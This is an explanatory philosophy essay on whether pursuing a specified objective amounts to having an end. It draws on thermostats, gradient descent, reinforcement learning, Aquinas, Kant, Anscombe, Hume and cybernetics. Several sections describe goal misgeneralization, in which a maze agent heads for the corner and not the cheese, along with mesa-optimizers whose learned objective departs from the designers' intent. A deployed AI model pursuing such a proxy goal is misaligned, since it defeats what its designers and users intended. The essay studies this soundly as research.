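# Optimization and aiming: does pursuing a specified objective amount to having an end?

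## What a target, an objective and an end are

Optimization is the adjustment of something, such as a factory schedule or the settings of a computer program, so that a chosen number rises or falls. Having an end seems different, because a person with an end takes something to be worth pursuing and acts for its sake. People often talk as if the two were the same, saying that a chess program is trying to win or that a boiler wants to keep the house warm. These phrases rarely mislead anyone, but it is harder to say whether they are ever literally true. Philosophers of action, machine-learning researchers and cyberneticists (students of feedback and control in machines and animals) have given conflicting answers, partly because they use the words "goal", "purpose" and "objective" for different things.

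### Three cases

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the temperature at its sensor is below 20 and off when it is above. If someone briefly opens a window, the room cools and then returns to about 20 degrees. Twenty degrees is the *target*, meaning the value or state towards which a process moves, whether or not anything represents it or wants it. A ball released on the side of a valley also has a target in this sense. The essay *The ground of optimization* classes the ball and valley together as an "optimizing system", because the ball reaches the same small set of resting places from anywhere in the valley, even if someone shifts it or changes its speed on the way. The essay counts this as a weak degree of optimization, since the ball withstands only a narrow range of disturbances. Nothing in the valley represents the bottom, whereas something in the thermostat does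 represent 20 degrees, at least to the extent that turning the dial changes the temperature at which the room settles.

The second case is a neural network that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained to steer a cartoon mouse through computer-generated mazes to a piece of cheese. The network takes the screen image as input and outputs a move. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers later placed it at random, the mouse still navigated the mazes competently, but it went to the top right corner.

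The third is a woman who decides to learn the cello. Nobody set her the task. She considered the piano but preferred the sound of strings, so she rented a cello and gave up her Tuesday evenings to lessons. She could have decided otherwise, and she may still stop.

### Objective functions and gradient descent

An *objective function* is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome or setting, which a procedure is then designed to raise or lower. When lower is better, the function is usually called a *loss*. For example, with a single adjustable number w, the loss (w − 3)² is 9 when w is 0 and falls to zero when w is 3. A person can see from the formula that 3 is the best value. Gradient descent instead computes the slope of the loss at the current value of w, which here is 2(w − 3), multiplies it by a small step size, and subtracts the result from w. With a step size of 0.1 and a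 starting value of 0, the first three steps are as follows.

| Step | w before | Slope | w after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −6 | 0.6 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −4.8 | 1.08 | 3.69 |
| 3 | 1.08 | −3.84 | 1.464 | 2.36 |

Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, so that after twenty steps w stands at about 2.97.

At each step the procedure uses only the slope at the current point. It never compares w with 3. If the loss had been −6w, which has no minimum, the slope at 0 would also have been −6 and the first step would have been the same.

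Where gradient descent ends up depends on the step size as well as the objective function. Dive into Deep Learning's *Gradient Descent*, a chapter of an online textbook, minimises x² starting from x = 10. With a step size of 0.2, x falls to 0.06 in ten steps, but with a step size of 1.1, every step overshoots and x grows to about 62. A chapter in another edition of the textbook, Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, uses a curve with two valleys. From the same starting point, a step size of 0.5 leads into the deeper valley and a step size of 2 leads into the shallower one. According to the same chapter, all the standard optimizers of deep learning, whatever their refinements, repeatedly find the slope and step the other way.

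Gradient descent also recovers from interference, much as the heated room does. *The ground of optimization* describes a program that uses gradient descent to compute the square root of two. A user can overwrite the current estimate while the program is running, and it still arrives at the right answer. In the example above, if someone changes w from 1.464 to 50, the next step brings it to 40.6 and later steps carry it back towards 3. This kind of recovery is part of what tempts people to say that a system is trying, and here it takes only repeated multiplication and subtraction.

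### Reward, policy, training and deployment

The maze program learned by reinforcement learning, a family of methods for tasks that call for a series of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary. An *agent* receives observations from an *environment* and responds with actions. The word is a term of art, which covers anything that fits this description and leaves open whether the thing acts in the sense in which a person does. The agent's *policy*, written π, is the mapping from situations to actions that it follows. A *reward function* R gives a number for each action in each situation, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total:

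V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

where s is the situation at each moment, a is the action, and E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple reward of this kind for their own maze agents. Reaching the goal object earns +1, every other move costs 0.1, and the run stops after 200 moves. A route of six moves scores 0.5, a route of sixteen scores −0.5, and a run that never arrives scores −20. Shorter routes score higher, although the designers wrote no separate instruction to hurry.

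During *training*, an algorithm runs the policy through many mazes and adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) so that moves which led to more reward than usual become more likely. This is the gradient method again, used to increase a quantity instead of reducing it. One of the maze networks, which *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines in detail, has 3.5 million parameters instead of the single w. *Deployment* is the use of the system after training, usually with the parameters fixed. The reward then has no further effect on the mouse's behavior, so an engineer could delete the reward function from the code and the mouse would run each maze exactly as before.

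### Four places where an objective may sit

"The objective of the maze program" can mean several things. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is "optimized to do" from what, if anything, it "optimizes for". Their example is a bottle cap. Someone searched through possible designs for one that holds water in a bottle, so the cap has a purpose, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Extending their distinction slightly gives four places to look for an objective: the designer's specification, the training procedure, the trained system, and an observer's description of the system's behaviour.

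The maze program's designers wanted the mouse to get the cheese wherever it was. Training rewarded the network for reaching the cheese, but the cheese was always in the top right corner of the training mazes. The same runs therefore reached both the cheese and the corner, so the rewards could not favour "reach the cheese" over "reach the corner".

A variant of the experiment shows the gap between wish and procedure more plainly. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The mouse went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding runs in which it had to cross the line to get there. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour, which no record of the rewards could show.

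Whether the trained system contains an objective depends on the network's internal workings. The network may represent some outcome and search for moves that lead to it, in which case Hubinger and colleagues would call it a mesa-optimizer. It may instead have a bundle of habits, such as a tendency to take upward and rightward passages, that happen to lead to the corner. In that case, nothing inside the network could be called an objective.

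Finally, an observer can describe the mouse as heading for the corner. Langosco and colleagues call this the *behavioral objective*, meaning the reward that the agent appears to be optimizing. The description fits imperfectly. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a network trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right five-by-five area goes to the corner in some new mazes and to the cheese in others. An observer who had watched only a few runs might have credited it with either goal. An observer can also find an objective in anything. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a brick can be said to maximise a function that scores 1 when it does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, and they consider such an objective uninteresting.

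Even in a thermostat, which involves no training, the target the user wants, the one the device regulates to and the one an observer infers can all differ. Suppose the installer has fixed the sensor above a radiator. The householder wants the room at 20 degrees, but the device holds the sensor at 20, and a visitor who measures a steady 17 at the armchair might take 17 for the target. The cellist has no designer's specification to consult, but observers can still mistake her aim, as when a neighbour concludes from her evening practice that she is out to annoy him.

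Writers on reinforcement learning differ on where the reward comes from. In Murphy's diagram, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its state with an internal goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) allows for both "subjective goals", where the agent can work out the reward from its own observations, and "objective goals", where an outside observer supplies it. Objective goals cover the common case in which a designer has the preferences and a separate system does the learning.

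### Ends, means and intentions

An *end* is what an agent acts for the sake of, and *means* are what the agent does or uses for its sake. A cellist practises scales in order to play in tune, and she wants to play in tune in order to play the Bach suites. If she wants to play the suites for no further reason, playing them is a *final* end, whether or not it comes last in time. Playing in tune is an *instrumental* end, which she aims at because of what it leads to. One can tell the two apart by asking whether she would still want something if it didn't lead to the other things she wants. She would presumably drop scales if they turned out to do nothing for her intonation. The same thing can also be both kinds of end, since some players come to enjoy scales.

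An objective function assigns a number to an outcome but does not record whether anyone wanted that outcome for itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn that reward functions often mix terminal goals (ends) with instrumental goals (means), because people's beliefs about how to get what they want influence the rewards they specify. A maze designer would make this error by rewarding each step towards the top right because they believe the cheese is usually there.

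Whether ends can be written as numbers is a separate question. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes to maximising the expected sum of a single received number. Bowling and colleagues worked out what this requires, treating a goal as a preference ordering over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. A reward function that depends only on the latest observation and action can express the ordering if and only if the ordering meets five conditions.

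Four of these are the classical axioms of expected utility. The ordering must compare every pair of options (completeness) and must not run in circles (transitivity). A preference for A over B must survive when each is mixed with the same chance of C (independence), and for any three ranked options some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). The fifth condition governs what happens when the same event t is placed in front of two different histories: the strength of the preference between them may change only by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Given all five, the value u of a history that opens with t and continues with h is

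u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

that is, the reward for the first event plus the discounted value of the rest.

The cellist might fail the first condition. She may have no ranking between a year of music and a year looking after her father, which is different from finding them equally good. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge this distinction and give justice and mercy as an example of things that may not be comparable. Where the conditions do hold, a reward function can represent what someone prefers. However, the theorem starts from a preference ordering and doesn't cover what it takes to have one. It applies equally to the designer's ordering and the agent's, so a system trained on the resulting rewards might or might not share the preference behind them.

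Much of the confusion comes from the word "goal". *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes its use in reinforcement learning as conflicted. One traditional use ties the word to maximising total reward, while its use for people and animals is broader. It works best as a neutral word for something pursued that nobody has yet shown to be an end in the full sense.

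An agent has an *intention* when it is set on doing something or bringing something about, as the cellist is set on playing the suites. *Intentionality*, despite the similar name, is the property of being about something. The cellist's belief that the cello is in the hall has intentionality because it is about the cello, but she can have that belief without intending anything. Every intention also has intentionality, because it is about something. If researchers find a pattern in the maze network that tracks the position of the cheese, they may have found a state that is about the cheese, but they would need more evidence to show that the network intends to reach it.

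### Four views of what having an end consists in

One view holds that a being has an end only if it adopted that end for reasons and could have declined it. A second identifies purpose with behaviour that feedback steers towards a target. A third holds that a system has a goal when crediting it with that goal best explains what it does. The fourth takes goals to be inner states that play the right role in producing behaviour and have the right kind of history.

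## The view that an end has to be chosen

The cellist weighed two instruments against each other, took up one, and could have taken up neither. Some philosophers think that only a being capable of something like this has ends at all. They have a short argument against treating optimization as the pursuit of an end:

1. To optimize is to change one's operations so that some number rises or falls.
2. To have an end is to grasp something as worth pursuing and to direct oneself to it.
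3. A thing can change its operations so that a number rises or falls without grasping anything as worth pursuing.
4. So optimizing is not by itself having an end.

Gradient descent on (w − 3)² moves w toward 3 even if nobody carrying out the procedure understands its purpose. A clerk could do the sums by hand without knowing what w stood for or why anyone wanted the loss to fall.

The argument may show that something can optimize without having an end, but it can't show that no optimizer has one. A cellist who tunes a string against a reference tone hears the two notes pulse at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies. If the tone is at 220 vibrations a second and her string is at 217, she hears three pulses a second, and she turns the peg until the pulsing stops. She is minimizing the pulse rate, and she also has an end.

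The conclusion that optimizing machines have no ends needs a further premise, usually that such a machine does nothing but optimize. But a physiologist could describe the cellist as nothing but cells exchanging chemicals and charge, and the cellist would still have an end, because her being set on playing may consist in some of that activity. Similarly, someone who describes a neural network as nothing but arithmetic has to explain why grasping something could not consist in a pattern of arithmetic. The trained network is also distinct from the procedure that trained it. Natural selection grasps nothing, yet it produced people who grasp things, so the fact that gradient descent grasps nothing does not settle whether the resulting network does.

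One can also reject the definition of an end in the second step, or dismiss the whole dispute as verbal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book on the dangers of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether a machine wants anything affects what one should predict. The definition does bear on at least one prediction. A being that pursues something because it thinks the thing is worth pursuing should tend to stop when it becomes convinced that the thing is worthless, whereas gradient descent would keep moving w towards 3 even if someone proved that 3 was worthless.

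### Arrows, animals and people

In the *Summa Theologiae*, written in the thirteenth century, the theologian Thomas Aquinas asks *Whether it is proper to the rational nature to act for an end*. He begins his answer by claiming that every agent acts for an end, including fire and stones. Most people who now hold that an end has to be chosen would reject this claim. He reasons that an agent with no settled tendency towards one effect would not do one thing rather than another. On his account, a rational being gets this tendency from its will, and other things get it from a natural inclination.

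Aquinas holds that people differ from other things in how they tend to an end. A person moves himself to it, whereas an arrow flies to the target because an archer aimed it. Things without reason don't know what an end is, so they cannot direct anything to one, and someone else has to direct them. Aquinas thinks that the whole of irrational nature is to God as a tool is to a craftsman. Elsewhere he gives clocks and engines as further examples, since their orderly movements display the reason of the people who made them.

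A thermostat fits Aquinas's scheme, with the householder as the archer. The maze network fits it less well, since the mouse went to a corner that nobody had aimed at. An arrow with a bent shaft also lands where nobody aimed, but one wouldn't expect a mere defect to steer the mouse competently through unfamiliar mazes to the corner. The scheme has no obvious place for a target that a made thing reliably reaches but that no rational being gave it.

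He makes finer distinctions in the question on *The voluntary and the involuntary*. An act is voluntary if its source lies within the agent and the agent has some knowledge of the end. These two conditions separate four cases.

| Case | Source of the movement | Knowledge of the end |
|---|---|---|
| A stone that someone throws upwards | Outside the stone | None |
| A stone that falls | Inside the stone, on Aquinas's physics | None |
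| A lion that moves towards a stag | Inside the lion | Imperfect |
| A person who takes medicine to get well | Inside the person | Perfect |

Imperfect knowledge of an end consists in apprehending the thing that is in fact the end, as when the lion sees the stag. Perfect knowledge also includes knowing the stag, or health, *as* an end and knowing how the means relate to it. Aquinas concludes that an animal that apprehends its end moves towards it at once, whereas a person can deliberate about the end and the means, and then pursue it or not.

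Aquinas allows that the inner source of a voluntary act can itself have a cause. An act can still be voluntary when something outside the agent sets off its appetite, as the sight of the stag does, or even when God moves the human will. On his terms, then, having makers would not be enough to show that a machine has no end of its own. The arrow lacks one because it has no knowledge of the target.

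### What can be chosen

Aquinas's word for choice is *electio*, the root of "electing", but on his account "electing an end" is close to a contradiction. In the question *Of Choice, Which Is An Act Of The Will*, he follows Aristotle in holding that people will ends and choose means. He reasons that someone who deliberates starts from an end and works towards something to do, so the end serves as a premise and the choice follows from the conclusion. A physician deliberating about a patient, for example, already takes health as her end and asks what will restore it.

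However, what is a starting point in one piece of reasoning can be a conclusion in another. Aquinas observes that health, which the physician takes for granted, can be a matter of choice for someone who has charge of the soul's good, since sickness sometimes serves the soul better. Similarly, the cellist's teacher starts from the aim of playing well and chooses exercises, but the cellist can ask whether playing well is worth her Tuesday evenings, given what else she wants from life. Any end can become a matter of choice if it serves a further one, except the last end, happiness, which people necessarily will and never choose.

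Aquinas also separates choosing from intending. In *Summa Theologiae*, he says that to intend health is to will to reach it through something else, such as medicine, and not merely to want it. A person can intend an end before choosing any means to it, as when she intends to get well but hasn't settled on a treatment. Intention also belongs primarily to whoever directs the work, as when an architect's command moves the builders towards what the architect intends. The designers of the maze program are in the architect's position, and the network is in something like the position of a builder who doesn't know what the building is for.

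These distinctions separate two conditions that a machine might have to meet to have an end. The first is that a being must *grasp* the end as worth pursuing. The second is that it must *elect* the end, adopting it for reasons when it could have declined. Aquinas requires the first, but he can't require the second for every end, because on his view everyone has happiness as an end and nobody elected it. If every end needed a further end to justify choosing it, the choosing could never start. So the view that ends have to be chosen is most defensible when it applies to particular ends, such as learning the cello, and allows that a being can have some ends without choosing them.

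The view also need not require an act of choosing. Most parents never decided to make their child's welfare an end. A defender can reply that parents have still chosen this end if they are able to ask themselves why they pursue it, see reasons for it, and change course if the reasons failed. That reply is plausible for an end like playing the cello, but it is strained for a child's welfare, since many parents could not stop caring about their children whatever reasons anyone gave them.

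### Compulsion, and the question "Why?"

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argues that other people can force someone to do things that are means to an end, but cannot force her to have that end. Parents can make a child practise scales for an hour a day by threatening to take away her telephone, but they can't make her practise for the sake of playing well, since she may be practising just to keep the telephone. Kant thinks that having an end is an act of freedom, and he treats the capacity to set ends as what distinguishes humanity from mere animality.

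Aquinas had reached a similar conclusion by distinguishing acts of the will itself, such as wishing, from acts that the will commands, such as walking. He argues that force can interfere with walking but can't produce a wish, because a wish is an inclination from within and force by definition comes from outside. For example, someone can drag a man along a road but can't make him willing to go by dragging him.

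Kant's claim concerns compulsion, so it is consistent with the fact that people often give one another ends by other means. The child's parents might take her to concerts until she falls in love with the instrument, in which case the concerts gave her something to find worth pursuing. The claim is harder to apply to machine training, because a training algorithm changes the parameters that determine what the network does, without threatening or restraining it. Kant has in mind a being that already has a will and can withhold it, and his claim leaves open whether someone could build a being with ends by adjusting its parts.

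In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe identifies intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. A man asked why he is moving his arm up and down might answer that he is pumping water. If asked why again, he might say that he is filling the house's tank, and then that he is filling it because the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people inside. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing and an end for the action as previously described. The question does not apply if the man did not know he was doing the thing he is asked about, as when he replies that he hadn't noticed his pump was squeaking.

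Answers to the question "What do you want it for?" have to stop somewhere, and Anscombe thinks they stop at a description under which the thing wanted appears desirable. Her example of a failure is a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he says he wants it for nothing, and that it isn't pleasant, useful or interesting, the listener no longer understands what he means by "want". The thing need not actually be good, but it has to seem desirable to him in some way.

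An engineer can explain why the maze mouse turned upwards by tracing the computation or by pointing to the training mazes, but these are causes, and the mouse has no answer of its own. That is some evidence that the network sees nothing desirable about the corner, but not proof. Anscombe herself allows that animals have intentions they cannot express. A cat, for example, stalks a bird without being able to say why. A language model, by contrast, can answer "Why?" on request, but it is hard to tell whether its answer has anything to do with what produced its behaviour.

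### Recent arguments about machines

In a 2026 essay for Aeon, which Science and Culture Today quotes at length, the philosopher Sasha Mudd describes a lecture at which a computer scientist said that large language models are intelligent because they optimise and get better at it with experience. Mudd objects that this treats reason as only a means to ends that come from elsewhere. Following Kant, she thinks people can also use reason to judge whether an end is worth having, by asking whether they can justify it, whether they can will it without contradiction, and whether pursuing it treats other people as mere tools. In her column for Prospect, Mudd also warns that AI tempts people to take a "merely instrumental view of intelligence".

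According to Mudd, prior states such as desires and drives cause a mechanical being to act, whereas a rational being can picture a future that does not exist yet, such as a repaired friendship, and act to bring it about. This ability does not separate people from machines very well, because chess programs also evaluate positions that have never occurred and choose moves that lead to them. It is also unclear whether acting for an imagined future excludes being moved by prior states, since the imagining is itself a prior state of the person who then acts. Mudd's stronger point is about evaluation. A chess program compares positions by their prospects of winning, and that comparison does not assess whether winning is worth the effort.

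Paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, a papal encyclical of May 2026, treats machine learning as statistical adaptation. This is a fair description of how a network's parameters get their values, but it does not settle whether a network with those values could grasp anything.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, tries to supply the further premise. He argues against the idea that large language models could be morally responsible. In his view, responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments that it can justify or repudiate. A liar has such commitments, unlike someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. An agent with commitments must have states that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet argues that language models meet neither condition, so they are not responsible for what they produce. The argument bears on ends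 because his leading example of a commitment, an intention to keep a promise, is also an end that someone has adopted.

Keshet distinguishes *intrinsic intentionality*, the kind of meaning that an agent's own states have, from *derived intentionality*, which depends on an interpreter. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, but a thermometer that shows 22 degrees in a colder room has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake, because its reading means something only to the people who use it.

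His title refers to the way language models generate text. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure picks one. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, about three in ten runs will produce "no". Keshet is right that this is no evidence that the model decides anything, since random variation in the output doesn't make anyone its author. But randomness isn't evidence against choice either. Someone who tosses a coin to decide between two restaurants still has dinner as an end. As Keshet notes, users can also remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, and his conclusion about such a model would be the same. His argument therefore depends on intrinsic intentionality and ownership.

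On intrinsic intentionality, Keshet relies on two older arguments. John Searle (1980) argued that manipulating symbols according to formal rules is not sufficient for understanding them. Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could acquire meaning if a system connects them only to other symbols. Searle's conclusion has the same limit as the argument at the start of this section, because a system that manipulates symbols could still understand them even if the manipulation isn't sufficient for understanding. Harnad's problem is most serious for models trained on text alone. Keshet extends it to models that also take in images and sound by citing studies in which text dominates their output. Those studies show that such models often use images poorly, but not that the models' states could never be about what the images depict.

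Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He describes models that learn to predict the next token of human text and generate their own text only after training. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs. This doesn't show that the model has ends, since reinforcement learning also just optimizes a number. But it means we can't tell what the finished system is like from facts about next-token prediction alone.

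Keshet answers several objections, including one from functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, anything with the right organisation has the state, whatever its material. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs would not make a system's states meaningful to it. Most functionalists would agree, because they care about the causal roles of states inside the system as well as its outward behaviour. To answer them, Keshet would have to identify an internal role that commitments play in people and nothing plays in a language model.

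Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even though earlier events caused it, provided that they caused it in the right way, typically through a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard and argues that language models fail it because statistical correlations govern what they do. But a statistical process can also respond to reasons. One could test whether it does by changing the reasons and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. A model that recommends a medicine and withdraws the recommendation on learning of an allergy has responded, at least outwardly, to a reason. Keshet therefore needs the stronger claim that the model does not recognise the allergy *as* a reason, which the statistical description alone does not establish.

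Keshet's last reply concerns models that produce moral arguments. A model may generate the claim that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a defence of breaking them in another, and Keshet says that it has no capacity to reconcile the two or to treat either as binding. People contradict themselves too, so his argument must depend on the missing capacity. If someone showed the model both passages and it revised one of them, Keshet could say that the revision was only more simulated reasoning. This may be true, but then no behaviour would count against his premise, and he would have to support it with a theory of meaning that functionalists reject.

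Someone can hold that ends require freedom without accepting Keshet's conclusion about machines. Another essay in Aeon takes from Kant and Hegel the idea that freedom makes human beings unique, but suggests that breaking freedom down into its components could help people recreate it.

### Reason and the passions

David Hume held that nobody reasons their way to an ultimate end. In 1739 he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions" (quoted in Science and Culture Today). On this view, reason discovers facts and works out means, while desires and aversions supply the ends. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume gives the example of a man who exercises to stay healthy. The man wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. If Hume is right and having an end means adopting it for reasons,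 then no one has any ultimate ends, which is hard to believe of someone who exercises to stay healthy.

Aquinas can accept much of Hume's objection, since he also thinks that deliberation starts from an end that nobody chose. They disagree about what moves a person toward that end. For Aquinas, the will tends toward what reason presents as good, while for Hume, reason alone cannot move anyone. Hume's objection therefore weakens the claim that every end must be chosen much more than the claim that an end must be something the agent sees as good.

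Kantians also object that people give up ends on reflection. The cellist might come to think that her lessons leave her father alone on the one evening he dreads, and stop going. A Kantian says that she judged the end unjustifiable and dropped it. A Humean says that her concern for her father was stronger than her love of the cello, and that she used reason only to see how the two conflicted. Both accounts fit what she did. Philosophers still disagree about whether judging that something isn't worth doing can motivate a person without relying on a desire she already has.

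The argument against equating optimization with having an end does not depend on whether Hume is right that people don't evaluate their ultimate ends. A Humean can replace "grasp something as worth pursuing" with "desire something", and gradient descent requires neither. On Hume's view, a machine would not have to evaluate its ultimate ends to have them, but it would have to contain something that functions as a passion. An objective that its designers put there might seem to qualify, but the objective function in a training program is a poor candidate because the finished network runs without it. By contrast, a man who exercises to avoid pain might well stop if he lost his aversion to it.

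### Animals and infants

A dog digs for a bone it buried yesterday, and a seven-month-old baby reaches for a rattle. Neither has considered whether to have its aim, yet it seems clear that the dog is after the bone. If so, a being can have an end without choosing it.

A strict defender can deny that the dog and the baby have ends, and say that they have appetites, which move them towards things they do not value. But then the word "end" no longer covers some of the clearest cases of going after something. A defender might add that the baby belongs to a kind of being that will later choose its ends. That is true, but it does not explain why the baby seems to want the rattle now, and it does not apply to the dog.

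Aquinas gives a better reply by allowing degrees. He cites with approval the saying that children and irrational animals "act willingly but not from choice". The dog perceives the bone and moves itself towards it, so its digging is imperfectly voluntary. It does not know the bone as an end or consider how digging relates to getting it. On this account, the dog has more of an end than the arrow and less of one than the cellist.

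Aquinas also considers a hound that seems to reason. While following a stag, it comes to a place where the road divides into three. It sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had worked out that the stag must have gone that way. Aquinas attributes this to an order that the hound's maker put in its nature, like the order a clockmaker puts in a clock's movements. His evidence is that all animals of one kind act in the same way, which they would not do if they were choosing.

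This is weak evidence, because dogs of the same breed track quite differently, and a language model gives different answers to the same question without choosing any of them. Uniform behaviour does not rule out choice either, since nearly everyone leaves a burning building. Animals also do not always move towards an end at once, as he supposed they do. A trained dog will sit in front of a full bowl until its owner lets it eat.

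Allowing degrees lets the view accommodate the dog and the baby, but then showing that a robot cannot deliberate about its aims would no longer show that it has none. One would have to show that the robot lacks even the kind of end the dog has. Onlookers credit the dog with an end because, when someone shuts the gate, it goes round by the gap in the fence and starts digging again in the same place, not because they have inspected its reasoning.

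## The view that purpose is behaviour steered towards a target

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow proposed that scientists could judge the purposes of animals and machines much as onlookers judge the dog's. They studied an object through its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that change it), and deliberately left out how it works inside. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

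### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues sort behaviour by asking four questions in turn, and each question applies only to behaviour that passed the one before.

| Question | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | A torpedo | A stone that someone throws |
| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition? | A torpedo that seeks a ship | A roulette wheel, a clock |
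| Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour on the way? | The same torpedo | A snake that strikes at a frog |
| Does the object head for where the goal is going to be? | A cat that chases a mouse | An amoeba that follows a moving source |

By these tests many machines have no purpose, even if their designers had one in building them. A clock runs in an orderly way but isn't heading for any final state. Someone may hit a target with a gun, but the gun fires just as well at random. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful. The philosopher Hans Jonas later rejected this kind of claim in his critique of cybernetics.

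Predictions can be of different orders. A cat chasing a mouse has to foresee only the mouse's path, while someone throwing a stone at a running animal has to foresee both the animal's path and the stone's. An archer faces a harder problem still. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction they can manage. It also reports that no qualitative difference between organisms and machines had yet appeared that would require separate methods of study.

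Their third question concerns *negative feedback*, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next, so as to close the gap. They call purposeful behaviour that works this way *teleological*, from the Greek word for an end. Scientists distrusted that word because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. The new definition avoids this problem because the torpedo's present error causes it to turn. Behaviour can therefore be teleological even if earlier causes fully determine it.

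### The thermostat's loop

Suppose a room loses half a degree every five minutes, and the heating, when on, adds one and a half degrees in that time, for a net gain of one degree. A thermostat set to 20 degrees checks the temperature every five minutes.

| Minutes | Temperature at the sensor | Heating | Change over the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | On | +1 |
| 5 | 19 | On | +1 |
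| 10 | 20 | Off | −0.5 |
| 15 | 19.5 | On | +1 |
| 20 | 20.5 | Off | −0.5 |
| 25 | 20 | Off | −0.5 |
| 30 | 19.5 | On | +1 |

From then on the temperature moves between 19.5 and 20.5. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 16, the heating stays on for four intervals and the cycle starts again. The feedback is negative because warmth at the sensor turns the heating off. If an electrician crossed the wires, so that warmth turned the heating on, a room at 21 degrees would keep getting hotter. *The Things We Do* describes an ancient device of this kind, which the inventor Ktesibios used to keep the water in a clock's vessel at a constant level, much as a modern toilet refills its cistern.

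A machine guided by feedback can also miss its target by correcting too much. Suppose a machine can both heat and cool a room, and each correction is two and a half times as large as the error. If the target is 20 degrees and the room is at 16, the machine adds 10 degrees and the room reaches 26. It then takes off 15, bringing the room to 11, and adds 22.5, bringing it to 33.5. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Such a patient's hand is steady at rest, but it swings more and more widely as he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, and the water spills.

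The comparison is the paper's most persuasive point, because the same description explains both a failing machine and a failing hand. But it concerns how people carry out a purpose rather than whether they have one, since the patient who spills the water still wants to drink.

### The exchange with Taylor

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacks nearly every definition in the paper. He observes that if behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever other things move around it, as a milestone would each time a cart went by. This objection does little harm, because the milestone supplies no energy and is therefore excluded at the first question.

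Taylor's remarks on goals are more damaging. The 1943 paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation" with another object or event, but it never defines "correlation". Taylor takes the word to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, a lorry that runs off the road under its own power and stops in a ditch has reached a goal, because its final condition is correlated with the ditch. The requirement of feedback excludes the lorry, because no signal from the ditch corrected its course. But the paper also allows purposeful behaviour without feedback along the way, such as a snake's strike, and the only test left for such cases is that the behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. Whether the strike counts as purposeful then depends on the interpreter's own idea of what snakes want.

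Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. In an example from their reply, quoted in *The Things We Do*, a car follows a man along a road, steered by either a person or mechanical controls. They saw no reason for a scientist to analyse the two cases differently if the car behaves the same way in both.

The example is more convincing over a short period than a long one. A human driver might brake on seeing that the man is his brother, because he would no longer want to hit him, whereas mechanical controls would brake only if something in them responded to brothers. A behaviourist can fairly answer that this is a difference in behaviour, which a longer study would reveal. But an observer would then have to know what the car would do in many situations that never arise, and much of the later debate is about whether anyone can specify those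 situations without already knowing the goal.

### Persistence and plasticity

Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel refined the account between the 1950s and the 1970s. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sets out what their versions share. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A falcon is plastic because it heads for its prey from wherever in the field it starts, and persistent because it alters its flight when the prey dodges.

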